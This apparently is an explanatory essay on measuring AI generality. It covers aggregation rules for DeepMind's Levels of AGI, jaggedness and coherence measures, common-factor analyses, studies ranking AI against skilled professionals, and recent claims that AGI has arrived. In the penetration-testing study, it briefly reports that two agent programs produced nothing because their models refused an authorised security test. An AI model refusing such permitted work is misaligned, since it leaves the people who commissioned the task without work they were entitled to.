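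Defenders of human tests can reply that a score needn't reveal how a system thinks, since the DeepMind taxonomy, like the Levels of AGI, concerns only what a system can do. But a claim about "reasoning" or "attention" covers more than the questions on one test, so it needs evidence that the system would score similarly on other questions of the same kind. Testing each faculty in several formats, as the DeepMind team recommends, would provide some of that evidence.

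Failures on easy tasks are less affected by this problem. If nearly everyone can count the objects in a picture and a system repeatedly can't, it has a weakness that most people don't share, whatever the ability is called. Testers still have to rule out a faulty setup. A pass is harder to interpret, because the system may still fail at tasks outside the test.

To validate a human test for AI, researchers would have to repeat on machines the work psychologists did on people. They would give many systems several tests of the same ability, then see whether the scores agree and whether they predict performance on real tasks. They would have fewer independent cases than psychologists do, because many leading models come from a few companies and resemble one another. They would also need to repeat some of the work as new systems appear, since a relationship that holds for one generation of models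 may not hold for the next.

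## Turning many task results into one level

Once testers have a percentile for each task, they have to combine the results into one level. "Levels of AGI" gives a system the highest level it reaches on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high share of tasks but don't specify the share. Changing it can move the same system by two levels.

### What "most" decides

A hypothetical system is tested on ten tasks and scores at the 99th, 99th, 97th, 95th, 92nd, 90th, 75th, 60th, 40th and 15th percentiles of skilled adults.

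| Share of tasks required | Result that decides | Overall level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Sixth best (90th percentile) | Expert |
| At least 80% | Eighth best (60th percentile) | Competent |
| At least 90% | Ninth best (40th percentile) | Emerging |
| All | Worst (15th percentile) | Emerging |

Under each rule, a single result decides the overall level. Under the 80 per cent rule, for example, the system would stay Competent even if its two worst results fell to zero or its two best rose to Superhuman. The overall level is therefore only as certain as the result that decides it. Under the majority rule, that result is exactly at the Expert threshold, so the system could drop to Competent overall if one more translator or programmer beat it.

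Morris and colleagues don't require 100 per cent because broad but imperfect generality would already have large effects, and because people are generally intelligent but not consistent at everything. They add that if a system keeps passing as testers add new tasks, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. This is reasonable if testers look hard for failures. But the argument doesn't cover failures they already know about, because in a percentage, being unable to identify birdsong counts as much as being unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

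### Splitting one task into several

The share also depends on how finely testers divide the tasks. Suppose the invented system's worst task is remembering past conversations, and testers split it into remembering facts, remembering instructions and remembering preferences. If the system does equally badly on all three, it is now Expert on six tasks out of 12, which is no longer a majority, so its level under the majority rule falls from Expert to Competent. Under the 80 per cent rule it falls from Competent to Emerging, because it is at least Competent on only eight tasks out of 12, or 67 per cent.

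Splitting a task that the system does well has the opposite effect. If testers replace programming, one of the 99th-percentile tasks, with programming in 11 different languages, the total becomes 20 tasks. The system is at least Expert on 16 of them and at least Competent on 18. It therefore rises to Expert under the 80 per cent rule and to Competent under the 90 per cent rule, with no change in its abilities.

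Testers still face this problem if they take their tasks from an existing list. In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues mention two lists that AI researchers use for benchmarks of professional skills. O*NET, an American government database, lists 232 work activities, while the European Commission's ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. Neither list was designed for its entries to count equally in a measure of intelligence.

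Testers could instead group similar tasks and give each group the same weight, or weight tasks by how often people do them. Grouping leaves a similar problem, since someone has to decide how many groups there are. Weighting by use is easier to defend for a product, but the weights would change as people found new uses for AI.

### How rare it is to be above average at everything

Matching the median person on every task is harder than it may sound. If ten abilities are unrelated, a person has a one in two chance of being above the median on each, and the chance of being above it on all ten is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 per cent.

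Human abilities tend to go together, which makes all-round competence more common than it would be if they were unrelated. Suppose that every pair of ten abilities has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. This can be modeled by giving each person 11 random numbers from the same bell curve, one for each ability and one that all ten share. Each ability score is its own number minus the shared one, so half of the variation in every score comes from the shared number, which produces the correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median on all ten abilities exactly when the shared number is the lowest of the 11, which has a one in 11 chance of happening.

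The same model gives the share of people who would pass each version of the "most tasks" rule at the median:

| Abilities above the median | If unrelated | If every pair is correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 38% | 45% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 5% | 27% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1% | 18% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

These figures compare people with the whole population. Far fewer would pass if the comparison group for each task were people skilled at it. The all-tasks standard also gets harder to meet as the list of tasks gets longer. With 100 abilities correlated at 0.5, one person in 101 would be above the median on all of them.

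A system that is Competent under a strict rule therefore need not resemble a typical person, who is above average at some things and below average at others. This also weakens one reason for expecting a very high pass mark. If the rule should allow for human inconsistency, even 90 per cent looks demanding, since more than four in five people would fail it.

### The level as a floor, with a measure of unevenness beside it

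In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues describe the level as a floor, a general baseline of capability with spikes above it. A literal floor would be the worst result, which would put the invented system at the 15th percentile and make it Emerging. But they also mention "lagging valleys" of lower performance, so they may not mean the strict minimum. They give no formula for the floor.

Morris and colleagues argue that the floor matters because a system needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much effect on society, however good it is at mathematics. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, since it changed how biologists study proteins despite having no breadth. They also expect that very uneven systems could transform some sectors long before the floor reaches the level of AGI. Someone who tracked only the floor could miss important changes, so Morris and colleagues propose a second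 number, the jaggedness index.

The index is the standard deviation of a system's z-scores across the tasks, after clipping:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

Here N is the number of tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped z-score on task i, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped z-scores. If the clipping limit is 3, J can range from 0 to 3. J is 0 for a system that scores two standard deviations below the human average on every task, and also for one that scores two above it on every task. Because J measures only unevenness, it means little without the level or the average z-score.

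In the earlier example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores were 1.99 on the mathematics exam and −1.02 on the visual puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro's were 2.29 and 0.47. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the scores, so it falls from 1.50 to 0.91. The average z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38. Morris and colleagues conclude that, in this simplified case, Gemini's abilities are becoming stronger and smoother.

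The choice of tests explains part of that fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks on the exam, so it could gain at most another 0.51 standard deviations there, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. A system with perfect scores on both would have a J of about 0.47, so almost any large improvement would have looked like smoothing. J also falls less, from 1.35 to 0.98, if the human spread on the puzzles is 33 percentage points, the minimum that the participants' results imply, instead of the 22.8 in the example.

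The two tests also have different comparison groups, contest students for the exam and online workers for the puzzles. If both models were compared with ordinary adults on both tests, their mathematics scores would be higher and they would look more jagged.

The invented system has a J of about 1.06 if its percentiles come from normal curves. People whose ten abilities are correlated at 0.5 would average about 0.65. Morris and colleagues use a group of people as the baseline because individuals are uneven too. A J of 0 means that a system has the same pattern of strengths as the group average, a pattern few individuals have. The researchers note that a system can be "human-level" on average without being "human-like", and J is meant to record the difference.

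A single number can't show where a system is strong. A system that is strong in chemical engineering and weak in ethical reasoning has the same J as one with those strengths reversed, though the first combination is the one that Morris and colleagues worry about. To tell the two apart, a reader needs the full list of z-scores, which they call the jaggedness profile.

### Penalising gaps in the average

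Another approach keeps a single score but makes weaknesses count for more. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati raises an objection like Reynolds's, that an ordinary average lets strengths hide gaps, and replaces it with a family of averages:

Mₚ = [(1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ]^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. When p is 0, the formula needs a special definition, and Mₚ is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores). As p falls further, Mₚ moves towards the lowest score. The final coherence score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

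Fourati applies this to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table also includes an invented case with two domains, scored 90 and 10.

| Type of average | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 32 | 7 | 24 |

(The published domain scores for GPT-5 add up to 57, but Fourati uses 58.) On this measure GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than half. Fourati regards 24 per cent as an upper bound, because the domain scores are themselves averages that hide gaps. For example, GPT-5 gets 60 per cent for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. A geometric mean of those parts would be close to zero.

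GPT-5's score is low mostly because it got zero in one domain, long-term memory storage. A single zero would make every average with p at or below 0 equal to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a constant, one millionth. The result depends heavily on that constant. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for memory storage instead of zero, its coherence score would have been half as high again, at about 36.

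The measure is also more sensitive than an ordinary average to how testers divide the abilities. Merging the two long-term memory domains would raise GPT-5's ordinary average only to 61 but more than double its coherence score, to about 54.

Fourati's second example, which uses 17 benchmarks and has no zero scores, works better. Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67, not far below its ordinary average of 72. The choice of average can also change which of two models ranks higher. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (about 40 against 42), mainly because it scored only 3.5 on a test of understanding computer screens. That low score would matter to someone who needs an assistant to operate a computer, but someone who needs help with mathematics might still prefer GPT-5.1 for its higher ordinary average.

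Fourati also compares the coherence scores with results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to the roughly 18 and 10 per cent that two versions of it scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and would not have matched if the puzzles had been harder or easier. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* itself cautions that no single number can capture general intelligence, and that a total describes only the tests that went into it.

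The objection to offsetting is strongest when a job needs several abilities at once. An assistant that can't remember instructions may fail at a long project however well it reasons. But many jobs don't need every ability. A translator, for example, can do without musical judgement. How much a gap should lower the overall score depends on the work, so no single value of p suits every purpose.

### Reporting breadth by degrees

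Testers can report how broad a system's competence is instead of adjusting the average. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades of generality, G.0 to G.5, describe this breadth. But G.4 again uses the word "most", so a system that succeeds in 55 per cent of human cognitive domains gets the same grade as one that succeeds in 95 per cent.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates AI systems separately on generality, how independently they act, how much they can affect their surroundings and how complex their goals can be. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both rated G.3 for generality, but Claude is one step higher on each of the other three. A scale that recorded only generality would show no progress between them.

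The grades become more informative when testers combine them with performance thresholds. If its ten tasks stand for ten domains, the invented system has a generality of G.3 at the Exceptional level, because it reaches that level in only two domains, and G.4 at the Expert and Competent levels. The underlying shares are more informative still. The system is at least Exceptional on 20 per cent of tasks, at least Expert on 60 per cent and at least Competent on 80 per cent. Readers can apply their own definition of "most" to these figures, although the figures still depend on how testers divided the tasks.

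### Whether AI test scores share a common factor

All these rules would produce similar levels if systems that did well on one task did well on the rest. People's scores do follow this pattern, and one underlying factor, called *g* for general intelligence, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looks for the same pattern in AI. He treats 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as tests. Nineteen of the models have scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in those scores, far more than in people's test scores.

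Some of that is a result of progress over time. Later models are better at almost everything, so mixing old and new models makes all the scores appear to move together. After Krakauer removes the trend, the factor's share falls to 77 per cent. He also compares models released within a few months of each other:

| Release period | Five tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7 models) | 92% (8 models) |
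| April to September 2024 | 77% (7 models) | 80% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | Too few models | 64% (4 models) |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before they answer. The results give this some support, but each period has only a handful of models. The drop to 64 per cent is based on four models, too few for a statistical test, and none of his tests confirms a second factor. Scores near the top of a benchmark also vary less, which can weaken correlations even if developers are not specialising.

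He also reports that most of the correlations between tests turn negative once he removes the common factor, and takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming. Removing the factor may itself produce much of this effect. The five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average. A model that is above its average on some tests must then be below it on others. With five equally variable tests, the remaining correlations would average −0.25 even without any real trade-off, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics and science, may still be informative.

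Larger samples also show a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Tests that required different abilities might produce a weaker factor.

The factor may also reflect something simpler than general intelligence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that it is often a stand-in for a model's size, the number of adjustable values inside it. Larger models tend to do better on every test. When Kearns builds size into the statistical model, the dominant factor disappears and the fit to the data improves. People have no close equivalent of size in this sense, so a factor that looks like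 human *g* may have a different cause.

The cause may not matter much for ranking AI systems against each other. If one factor accounts for three-quarters of the variation, a single score is a fairly good guide to which of two models will do better on a similar test. But the Levels of AGI compare systems with people, and a common factor is much less useful for that because it describes how models differ from one another and leaves out any strength or weakness they all share. Suppose three models are at the 80th, 90th and 99th percentiles of people in mathematics and at the 5th, 10th and 15th in memory. They rank in the same order on both, yet no single level describes any of them well. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so that test would contribute nothing to the common factor in a comparison of those two models.

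## Studies that rank AI against skilled people

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to measuring an AI system's percentile among skilled people on a single task, but most had few participants or reported a measure other than a percentile.

### Ten security professionals and a university network

In a penetration test, a security expert tries to break into a network with the owner's permission and reports its weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers found candidates through referrals, professional organisations and security communities, then chose among them using a questionnaire about education, certificates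 and published discoveries.

Each professional received a flat $2,000 and a virtual machine set up for security testing, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same virtual machine, and only their first ten hours counted. Points for each weakness depended on how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do.

The best AI entry was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own software, which coordinates a team of language models. It scored 95.2 using a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of the ten professionals scored 111.4 and the other nine scored less than ARTEMIS, which puts ARTEMIS at the 90th percentile of this sample, exactly the Expert threshold. Readers can also work out from the published scores how many of the professionals each system would outscore if only one kind of point counted.

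| System | Total score | Difficulty points only | Damage points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows use the same model in different software, and its rank on the total score varies from the median to the bottom. Two other agent programs found nothing because their models refused the task.

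The sample is also too small to settle which level the best system has reached. If the ten professionals had been chosen at random, the system could outscore anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent of all such professionals. They weren't, and the one person who beat ARTEMIS had studied the network before receiving the virtual machine, which sped up the later work. Two of the system's 11 reports were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. The scoring formula doesn't penalise false reports, but a client who has to check every report might rank the system lower.

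### A hiring test with a thousand applicants

Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a much larger comparison that began as a hiring test. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 applicants have taken it for jobs at Anthropic as performance engineers, who make programs run faster. They tried to reduce the number of clock cycles that a piece of code needed on a simulated computer chip. They worked at home and could use AI tools, with four hours in the first version and two in the second. The chance of a job gave them a stronger incentive than most studies can offer.

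By May 2025, Hume judged that more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole test to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the model Competent relative to the applicants. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume wrote a second version of the test that started where Opus 4 began to struggle. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour score by any applicant, which that applicant had achieved by relying heavily on Claude 4.

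The comparison has many participants and is scored without human judges. But Hume does not publish the distribution of scores, so "almost all" could mean 95 per cent or 99. Some applicants also had little experience on paper, and several of the best people Anthropic hired this way came straight from university. The same score could therefore rank higher or lower among working performance engineers than among applicants.

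The ranking also depends on the time limit. Opus 4.5 tied for first place at two hours, but the best human solution with unlimited time was well ahead of Claude's best. A single percentile would hide that difference. Hume has since replaced the test with unusual programming puzzles, after checking that Opus 4.5 failed the first of them. This makes sense for hiring, but results on the new test would understate how the model compares with engineers on ordinary work, because Hume chose the puzzles partly for being hard for AI.

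### Professional work judged in pairs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the broadest comparison and covers 44 occupations that people mostly do at a computer. OpenAI recruited professionals who had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, and who passed a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These professionals turned their own work into tasks, each with a request and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public each took a person 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at typical wages.

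Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human's work with an AI's, both unlabelled, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's later *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

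The graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, those experts preferred GPT-5's work in about 23 per cent of their ratings. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. Claude often wrote in the first person, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Graders may also have rewarded attractive documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48 per cent for PowerPoint files but 14 per cent for plain text. However, Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations.

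### Why a win rate is not a percentile

A system can have a 50 per cent win rate against professionals without being at the 50th percentile. If it always beats half of them and always loses to the rest, it is at the median. But if it beats every professional half the time, it is level with all of them, and a tiny improvement would put it ahead of everyone.

To make the difference exact, let pᵢ be the probability that the system's work beats that of professional i on a typical task. The win rate W is the average of pᵢ over all the professionals. The percentile P is the share of professionals for whom pᵢ is above one half, meaning that the system usually does better than they do. With P and W both written as fractions, W limits P only loosely:

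max(0, 2W − 1) ≤ P ≤ min(1, 2W)

The lower limit applies when the system always beats the people below it and wins half its comparisons with everyone else. The upper limit applies when it wins barely more than half its comparisons with the people below it and always loses to the rest. If ties count as wins, Claude Opus 4.1's win rate of 47.6 per cent is compatible with any percentile from 0 to 95. GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9 per cent is compatible with any from 70 to 100, so it could be Competent, Expert or Exceptional.

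A more realistic model narrows the range. Suppose that professionals' average quality follows a normal curve, and that each piece of work, human or AI, varies around its maker's own average. Let r be the standard deviation of one maker's work divided by the standard deviation of the professionals' averages. If z_W is the z-score that corresponds to the win rate, the system's z-score among professionals is

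z = z_W × √(1 + 2r²)

For a win rate of 84.9 per cent, z_W is about 1.03, which gives these results:

| How much one maker's work varies (r) | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 85th | Competent |
| As much as the professionals differ (1) | 96th | Expert |
| Twice as much (2) | 99.9th | Exceptional |

When the quality of people's work varies from task to task, the win rate moves closer to 50 per cent, because even a weak professional sometimes produces something excellent. In this model, a win rate above 50 per cent therefore understates the AI's percentile. Disagreement among graders has a similar effect.

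GDPval can't show which row is right. It has one human product for each task, and its public set has only five tasks per occupation, so nobody can use it to estimate how much one accountant's work varies or how much accountants differ from each other. To estimate both, testers would need several pieces of work from each of many professionals.

A win rate can still be more useful than a percentile to someone deciding whether to delegate a task. It estimates how often the AI's work will be at least as good as an experienced professional's, and it counts the system's poor results as well as its good ones. Patwardhan and colleagues also like it because it has no fixed ceiling. Once models beat the human work nearly every time, testers can use stronger AI work as the standard instead, though the score would then no longer compare the system with people.

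### Beating the best of a few experts

*TasteVal* compares models with the best human attempt at each of eight AI research tasks. Experts and models could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The score is a compute multiplier, the computing time the best expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it typically needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert.

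Beating the best expert on a task is harder than beating the average expert, but probably easier than reaching the 90th percentile. With 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three people attempted each one. The best of n randomly chosen people is, on average, at percentile 100 × n/(n + 1) of their group, which is the 75th when n is 3. The chance that any of the three is in the top tenth is only 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). A model can therefore beat the best expert on most tasks and still fall short of the Expert level.

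The 95 per cent interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It comes from resampling the tasks and the runs on each task, and doesn't account for the chance that three other experts might have set a higher standard. But the multiplier in *TasteVal* shows how far ahead a model is, which a percentile can't. Opus 5.5 cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

### Perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

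Competitions avoid part of the recruitment problem because strong people enter them anyway. Seven of the 666 contestants at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai got perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu also got perfect scores. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the best systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 out of 42 a year earlier.

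The companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu told reporters that the rules prohibited human help and that the Olympiad's organisers graded the answers. These conditions address two common worries, that a model has seen the questions before and that its developer has marked its answers generously.

A system with a perfect score beats 659 of the 666 contestants and ties with the other seven. That puts it at the 98.95th percentile if ties don't count, just below the Exceptional threshold of 99, and at the 99.5th if half of them do. Since no higher score is possible, whether a system can reach Exceptional on this exam depends on how ties are counted.

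The contestants are also the wrong group for a skilled-adult percentile, since they must be under 20. National teams choose them for their talent at short, difficult problems, and most adult mathematicians would probably do worse. Ranking a system among them therefore sets a very high standard for contest mathematics, but gives little evidence of how it would rank among research mathematicians.

### What goes wrong with human baselines

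Many reports that include a human score omit the details needed to judge it. Of the 49 such reports in the *HumanVQA* audit of image benchmarks, 28 left out the number of participants. Some comparisons assume the human result instead of measuring it. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets people at 100 per cent for office and household tasks because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. That may be a fair guess about whether people can do the tasks, but it provides no distribution of human scores from which to calculate a percentile.

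When researchers do test people, they often test very few. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested eight licensed doctors in Warsaw, five specialists and three in their second year of training. The study controlled the test conditions unusually carefully. The doctors practised on the software the day before, then worked in one room for about six hours with an independent observer present. They were paid, had no part in developing the AI, and had not seen the cases before. But even if a system beat all eight, it would probably be safe to conclude only that it was above the 69th percentile of such doctors. That estimate also assumes a random sample, and the researchers recruited the doctors by direct outreach.

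Test conditions can change the result as much as the choice of people. For *HumanVQA*, 153 people answered questions about pictures, with two possible answers in the main experiment. Each person answered under four viewing conditions. In the hardest, they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Average accuracy was 67 per cent in the hardest condition and 81 per cent in the easiest. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the human average for the hardest condition, but only six beat it for the easiest.

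The human scores in the original reports can be higher still. One benchmark asks about tiny details in large pictures. Its creators reported 99 per cent human accuracy, but the *HumanVQA* participants got 61 per cent on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited time. They saw the pictures at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been impossible to see. The two groups also answered different sets of questions in different formats. The same model could look far worse than people or far better, depending on which figure a reader saw.

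Unequal tools cause similar trouble in medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that in one well-known comparison on difficult diagnoses, the doctors were generalists who worked without a search engine. That tests what doctors remember, but a patient would want to know how the AI compares with a doctor who can look things up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which resources people had and to report any differences between the human test and the AI test. It also asks them to explain why they use a human result other than the average, such as the best attempt in *TasteVal*.

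Motivation gets less attention. A flat fee, like the $2,000 in the penetration test, pays the same for careful work as for careless work, although professional pride may partly make up for this. If people don't try as hard as they would at work, the AI looks better than it is. Romero and colleagues add that many studies leave out the uncertainty in their human scores, so a model that is one point ahead of a small group can appear to have overtaken people.

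A large, well-documented human sample can't make up for a task that measures the skill poorly. In the Divergent Association Task, people name words that are as unrelated as possible, and a program measures the distance between their meanings. The task is easy to give to thousands of people, which let Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 did better than 96 per cent of them. But *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the task measures creativity in language models, since in people it mainly captures novelty. As a check, it compares the models with a program that picks random words and another that exploits the scoring method, neither of which is creative. It would be a mistake to call GPT-4 an Expert at creativity on this evidence.

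### What one sound measurement would take

Suppose testers want to know whether a system is at or above the 90th percentile of lawyers at drafting commercial contracts. They would need to do the following:

1. Define the group, for example licensed lawyers who have drafted such contracts in the past two years. Draw a random sample from a professional register and report how many refuse to take part.
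2. Recruit enough of them. If the system is really at the 95th percentile, about 200 lawyers give a four-in-five chance of showing that it is above the 90th.
3. Give each lawyer several new contracts to draft, say five. With only one each, the share of lawyers that the system beats would be just another win rate.
4. Give the lawyers and the system the same instructions, documents and time limit, and let both use the tools that lawyers normally have. Pay a bonus for good work.
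5. Choose the system's software and settings in advance, and average several runs. Testing many versions and reporting the best would inflate its rank.
6. Have other lawyers compare the contracts without knowing who or what wrote them. A Google study covered in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* suggests at least ten judges for each item, where GDPval had three.
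7. Publish the full distribution of human results, with an interval that reflects the choice of lawyers, contracts and judges.

The cost can be roughly estimated from the figures in *GDPval*. At $361 each, 1,000 contracts would cost $361,000. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that one expert review costs $86, so ten reviews of each contract would add $860,000. That makes about $1.2 million for a single task, before recruitment and bonuses. Reviewers might get faster with practice, but experienced lawyers charge more than the typical wages used in these estimates.

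Most of the money would go to judging, so tasks that are scored automatically, such as by counting clock cycles in Hume's test, are much cheaper to measure. Employers and licensing bodies could save even more, because they already test large numbers of motivated people. They would only need to give an AI system the same unseen questions under the same rules and publish where it ranked.

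## Where current systems have been placed

Nobody has measured enough tasks to work out a system's overall level by the rule in *Levels of AGI*. The overall ratings published since 2023 are therefore judgements, and many use a different standard from the one in the paper's grid.

### Ratings from Google DeepMind

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. When they revised the paper two years later, they renamed Level 4 but kept the passage about the chatbots, including its original date. They also left every level of general AI above Emerging marked "not yet achieved" and added no newer systems to the grid. The revision is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of 2025 models.

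Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the original Levels paper, also worked on *From AGI to ASI*, first posted in June 2026. In it, Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with Competent AGI and describe current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", which makes the models Emerging on the grid. A later revision keeps this verdict but lists impressive work by AI, such as a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues compare AI with the median human, which is an easier standard than the median skilled adult used for the Competent level, so models that miss the easier standard also miss Competent on the same tasks.

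In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg described AI systems as superhuman at language and knowledge tasks but weak at visual understanding and continual learning, which means picking up new skills over time and keeping them. He put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent and expected full AGI within a decade.

In September 2026 Legg became a director of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In the essay, Legg and the other directors acknowledge that current AI can't do certain simple things, but they expect this to change before long. Demis Hassabis, another director, told CMSWire that "all" includes the highest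 levels that people reach. That is much more demanding than Competent AGI (Level 2), which requires only median skill on most tasks.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, citing Astra's abilities. Legg disagreed in a Financial Times interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He thinks Astra doesn't even meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns most economically valuable work. He also kept his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

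Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition of AGI to Level 4, Exceptional AGI. If Brockman was using that definition, his claim would put Astra three levels above the chatbots of 2023. Someone who rejected the claim could still rate Astra as Competent or Expert.

Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a comment in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. As Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises it, they argue that AI has reached human-level intelligence by any reasonable criteria. They define general intelligence as a combination of breadth and depth that requires neither perfection nor universal ability. Like other critics of demanding definitions, they object that a machine able to do almost everything "a human" can do would need the combined abilities of many experts, a standard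 no individual could meet. They see no reason to ask more of AI than of a physicist, who isn't expected to match Einstein.

This is a good objection to Hassabis's standard but a weaker one to Competent AGI, which already allows imperfections and requires only median performance. Still, the Levels rule compares a system with different specialists for each task, so Chen and colleagues could fairly say that it too describes a composite. Duraisamy agrees that something important has arrived but calls it "jagged" and "operational" AGI, because the models perform like experts on some cognitive tasks and fail at others.

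Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, told Musser that it came with the first large language models. He thinks a model must acquire broad knowledge of the world to learn to predict language, and that this makes its possible uses open-ended. He treats the level of intelligence as a separate matter, so his claim is about the grid's general column, which a system can enter at Level 1.

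Musser also interviewed two AGI pioneers who disagree. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text and computing power. That may be a good research goal, but it concerns how a system gets its abilities, which the first principle of *Levels of AGI* excludes. Ben Goertzel says that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. A lack of creativity would count against Astra on the grid, but being limited to what Goertzel can do would not, because even an Expert system need not surpass the best people.

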